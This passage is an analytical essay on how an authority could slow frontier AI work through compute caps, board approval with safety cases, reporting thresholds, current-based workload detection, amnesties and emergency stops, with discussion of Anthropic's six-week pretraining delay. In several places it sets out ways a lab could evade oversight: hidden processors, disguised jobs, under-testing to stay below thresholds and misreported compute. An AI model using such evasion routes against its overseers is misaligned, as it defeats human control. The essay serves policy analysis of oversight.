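An authority that owns the data centre can switch off A's machines without understanding A's research. But that would also stop A's permitted work, so the authority will usually want to switch off only the processors that are making models more capable, and to do that it has to know what each processor is doing.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to show how much of their computing goes to capabilities research. A company would log every job on its processors, sort the jobs by whether they help make future models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. The share that goes to capabilities research could then be capped. Larsen and Dean, whose organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would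 delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by about a year.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would cut it by about three quarters. The research would slow by less. If researchers and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, methods would improve at about half the old rate.

A could try to avoid the cap by calling its experiments safety research. Larsen and Dean would make this harder by counting any job that benefits capabilities at all toward the cap, even if it also benefits safety. They admit many cases will be difficult to classify.

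The cap also fails if A has processors that the auditors don't know about. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, hidden processors would undermine nearly every way of slowing a team, including those that don't restrict computing directly. For example, if the authority forbids A to use a new model for research, A can run the model on hidden machines. The tools for checking compliance are still immature. David (in Somerville, 2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres.

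### Permission before each stage

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project, a team needs a board's permission before pretraining (the first main stage of training), again afterward, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets more access to systems or data. Each time, the team must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that it is safe to go on. The team may continue only if a supermajority of the board agrees.

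Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. She suggests modelling its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members and oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The energy department must respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. If an AI board had five members and needed four votes to approve a model, any two members could block it.

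The board would have to know enough to judge a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full one for a much more advanced model, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, agrees about the science but expects auditors to let dangerous models through, because the judgements will be confusing and the pressure to continue strong. Companies would then carry on as before, with a stamp of approval. The two disagree mainly about whether a board will refuse permission when it can't tell whether a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule makes refusal easier but doesn't guarantee it.

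### If A doesn't report

Before any of this can happen, the board has to know that the model exists. Hastings-Woodhouse would make teams report at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), whenever they scale up their effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a published list. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the ones that trigger a pause, to give the leadership some warning.

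A could get around all three. It could file its quarterly report on time but leave out the hidden project. It could avoid testing for the listed abilities, or test and not report the results. Effective compute is hard for the authority to check because it counts better methods as well as more processors. Suppose A must report each fourfold increase. If it doubles its processors and makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold, but the authority's meters show only a doubling.

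The rest of the design works better against a team that stays silent. The board would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors. An internal audit team would check that everyone followed the rules, and any member of staff could stop a training run through a designated contact. That contact should work for the authority, because one who worked for A's leader might do nothing.

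The authority could also require an approval number from the board before any large job could start on the processors. If A stayed silent, it could not run large jobs on its machines. To do the forbidden work, it would have to disguise it as an approved job or find processors elsewhere, and inspectors could look for signs of either.

### People and money

If the authority knows which researchers matter, it can move them to other work quickly and easily. A might list 40 people as AI researchers when only five of them have the ideas, and moving any other five would achieve little. Even if all of A's researchers mattered equally and the authority moved half of them, Cotra's assumptions imply that methods would still improve at about 70% of the old rate. Moving researchers will probably slow A less as AI does more of the research.

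Dismissed researchers stop working for the authority but keep what they know, and a rival may hire them. The authority may also need them to explain the model they built. But leaving everyone in place is risky too, as Yeltsin found with the people who ran the germ weapons programme.

Cutting the budget requires the least technical knowledge and is usually the slowest option. If the authority sets budgets once a year, it will wait six months on average for the next one, and A may already have paid for its processors. A budget cut is more useful as a threat for next year than as a way to stop current work.

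### Ten months of progress in five

Suppose the authority takes three months to detect A's forbidden work and two more to decide what to do, and that A is moving at twice the usual rate, which is METR's best guess for Anthropic. A then makes ten months' worth of ordinary progress before anything stops it.

| Change | Months before work stops | Ordinary progress A gains first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 months |
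| Decide in one month | 4 | 8 months |
| Detect in six weeks | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Stop work on detection, then decide | 3 | 6 months |
| Detect in one month | 3 | 6 months |
| Detect in one month, and stop work at once | 1 | 2 months |

Stopping the work by default while the authority decides saves four months of ordinary progress. Detecting A earlier would save as much only if the authority cut detection time from three months to one. That might be very hard, but the authority can change the default by rewriting its rules. The default helps even more with work that A declares, because A gains nothing until it has permission.

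If A is speeding up, each month saved is worth more. Suppose its rate of progress rises evenly from 1.5 times the usual rate in the first month to 2.5 times in the fifth. It still gains ten months of progress in total, but 4.75 of them come in the last two months. A quicker decision and earlier detection both remove those fastest months.

The stricter default, stopping work on suspicion, also delays honest teams. Suppose the authority investigates ten suspicious projects a year and only one is guilty. If all ten stop for two months, the nine honest ones lose a total of 18 months of work. If the authority decides within two weeks, they lose only about four months. An authority that wants to stop work on suspicion therefore needs to decide quickly, or it will soon come under pressure to stop using the power.

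Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedure shows how quick this might be. Someone who halts a training run would have to justify it in writing within about an hour, and a credible case would reach the board within several more. She models urgent warnings on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But delivering a warning is much easier than deciding what it means. OpenAI's engineers, for example, saw some of the unauthorised traffic two months before anyone there understood it.

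Her rules also don't cover what happens if the board can't agree. Extending a pause needs approval from increasingly senior people, but resuming training needs a supermajority. If three members vote to resume and two vote against, it isn't clear whether training restarts. The authority should settle that before the first emergency.

Detection may get much faster on machines the authority can reach. In a small test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current going into an AI processor and caught disguised training after a median of three seconds. The method can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the examiner is recording what permitted work looks like. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. With a sensor on each of 20,000 processors, that rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour,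 so the authority would have to wait for alarms from several machines.

### Why report bad news?

The authority still learns about a dangerous model fastest when the team reports it. But teams will report less if an honest report leads to a hold, and asking for reports is of little use if they never change what the authority does.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) sets out the general rule for offenders who can confess. People will report themselves if the penalty for doing so is no greater than the chance of getting caught times the penalty they would then face. If the authority sets the two equal, people have the same reason as before not to break the rule, and inspectors don't have to examine those who have confessed.

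In the earlier example, A has a one in ten chance of losing 300 if it hides a result, so it loses an average of 30 by hiding. If A loses 10 for each month of a hold, it will accept a three-month hold but hide any result that would bring a ten-month one.

A reward of 70, such as computing for other work, would make up the difference for a ten-month hold. But a team whose project is failing anyway might lose only 20 from the hold, so it could gain by exaggerating the danger to collect the reward.

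If the authority penalises only concealment, it doesn't have to pay anyone. This also matches Kaplow and Shavell's result that the best scheme for several kinds of offence puts the greatest possible penalty on lying and no further penalty on a truthful report. But A regards the hold as a penalty, even if the authority doesn't call it one. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the authority would have to threaten a loss of 1,000 to make honesty worthwhile, and that may be more than A has to lose.

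An amnesty is useful when a team has already broken a rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested safe-harbour arrangements, which protect people who disclose a risk from some legal consequences, so that risks come to light early enough for someone to act. A permanent and complete amnesty would weaken the rule, because A could do the forbidden work, keep what it learned and confess as soon as an inspector seemed to suspect something. The authority could limit the offer to work done before a certain date and to confessions made within a month.

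It could also offer the amnesty only to the first person who confesses, as competition authorities do with companies that fix prices. Suppose three people know about A's hidden project, and one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that inspectors will find it and a 20% chance that a colleague will confess first. The possibility of a colleague confessing raises the risk of staying silent from 10% to 28%. In price-fixing cases, though, many companies confess only after an investigation has begun, so an amnesty is probably a poor substitute for inspections.

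Publishing the rules in advance would also remove a reason to hide alarming scores. If A's researchers don't know whether such a score will bring a two-week review or the end of their project, they may hide it for fear of the worst. Hastings-Woodhouse's gap between the reporting and pause thresholds helps too, since a team's first worrying report brings attention but doesn't pause its work. But a team that knows the pause threshold can limit its testing so that its scores stay below it.

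The most thorough solution is a slowdown that doesn't depend on what teams report. Lifland calls this unconditional pacing and gives the example of limiting AI research to 10% of a company's computing power, however safe or dangerous its models seem. A team then gains nothing by hiding what its models can do. Westover argues that when holds depend on evidence of danger, companies become less willing to run the tests most likely to find it, and an unconditional limit avoids this problem too. But it slows harmless work as much as dangerous work, and teams would still have a reason to hide processors.

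### Threats the authority may not carry out

All of these figures depend on the authority doing what it threatened. Suppose it has threatened to close A for a year if A conceals a dangerous model, and it then finds that A has concealed one. Closing A would prevent harm that the authority values at 40, but it would also lose a year of results worth 60. The authority would rather give A a stern warning, and A could have predicted that from the start.

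The threat becomes believable if B can take over half of A's work, because closing A then loses only 30. So a second team helps the authority discipline teams as well as compare them. The authority could also threaten something that would lose less, such as replacing A's leader and keeping the researchers.

An overseer with strong powers may not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They argue that a warning works only if its recipient believes an order will follow.

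Fear of a foreign rival makes a long hold even less believable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China's progress continued unchanged, a year's hold on every American team could erase that lead.

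Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones because, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If half of China's progress depended on American work, a one-year hold would shorten the American lead by six months instead of twelve. An authority with a six-month lead would still lose all of it.

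The authority also needs to ask who told it how close the rival is. A's leader has a strong incentive to say that the rival is only weeks behind, particularly when the authority is considering a hold. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate division to follow other countries' progress. That division could protect the authority from such exaggeration if it doesn't rely on A's researchers for its estimates.

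### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

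The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every three months, a training run that starts six weeks late gets nearly 40% more out of each processor. Lifland warns that delaying only training runs lets unused progress build up, and that this progress could cause a sudden jump when training resumes or help whoever steals it.

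The 14-day wait slows the research itself, by keeping the newest models out of it.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from the same model. Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

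Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Amodei was describing how much ground Anthropic could lose in a race, and a company can give up a good deal of its lead without postponing the danger by much. The delay may still be useful as a signal. Westover argues that people find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop later, and that slowing down now is better evidence that the company is sincere.

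Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its processors to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside the company may also be able to tell whether the pause is real.

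In this case, a company's leadership slowed its own staff. Amodei didn't have to discover a hidden project or prove that it broke a rule. He could choose a delay the company could withstand, and he can end it when he likes. This is much more like B deciding to start its next model late than like an authority stopping A.

### Testing the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions for anyone who claims to control a frontier AI system. Who inside the organisation can stop the work, and who answers for letting it continue? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A good answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested.

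Anthropic's delay answers the first half of the first question fairly well. Amodei announced the delay himself, and it runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. The company says it has already begun. Anthropic does worse on the second, since METR can publish its disagreement but can't stop a training run.

A team can build models faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose B finishes a new model every two months and a proper review takes three. After a year, B has built six models and reviewers have finished with four. If B doubles its speed, it builds twelve and leaves eight unchecked. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for findings and doubts that pass unresolved from one model to the next. They recommend that a laboratory state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. If B had to wait for each review, it could build at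 most four models a year, however fast its researchers worked.

An authority could run a drill to test whether it can stop a team's work. It might order B, without warning, to halt a harmless training run for a day, then measure how long the processors took to go idle. If it took two hours, the authority could use that figure in its planning. If it took nine days because nobody at B knew who could give the instruction, it would be much better to learn that in a drill than in an emergency.

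### One authority or several companies

A single authority over A and B could act on what it knows faster than a regulator of separate companies, because it already controls the processors, the budget and the jobs. It could also set one pause threshold for every team, so a careful team wouldn't fall behind a reckless one. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage of a government project. Companies can't arrange it themselves, because none can slow the others' work. The government might also be able to reserve the necessary processors for its own project, which would prevent A from continuing its work elsewhere, though she says it is disputed whether American law allows that.

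But the authority wants the results. Unlike a regulator that halts a company's model, an authority that halts A delays its own project, and it may have to explain to a minister why a rival country is catching up. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that project leaders facing inconclusive tests might tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken. She proposes a board that judges only technical safety, with separate teams to estimate risk and to manage it. However, the president would appoint the board and might choose people who also wanted to move quickly.

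Regulators of separate companies often can't see internal models, and Westover worries that they might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, Lifland thinks a government should have the power to block dangerous training and internal use. He expects the judgements to be contested, but thinks the companies would weigh the public's interest even less accurately.

A single project may also lose its outside critics. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent groups such as METR, since the project may already have drafted most of the laboratories' staff. Those experts would be useful on the board but could no longer speak freely about what they saw. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another.

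Having more centres makes it less likely that all of them miss a danger, provided they don't all rely on the same report from A. But it also means harmless models are stopped more often. If three centres could each stop A, and each independently had a 10% chance of stopping a harmless model, at least one would do so 27% of the time.

A secret project could keep some outside scrutiny by following one of Rosenbacke and colleagues' rules, to classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. For example, the authority could announce that it had ordered a hold in March and lifted it in June, and name the official responsible, without revealing what the model could do. Critics would know whom to question, and if a year passed without any holds, they could ask why.
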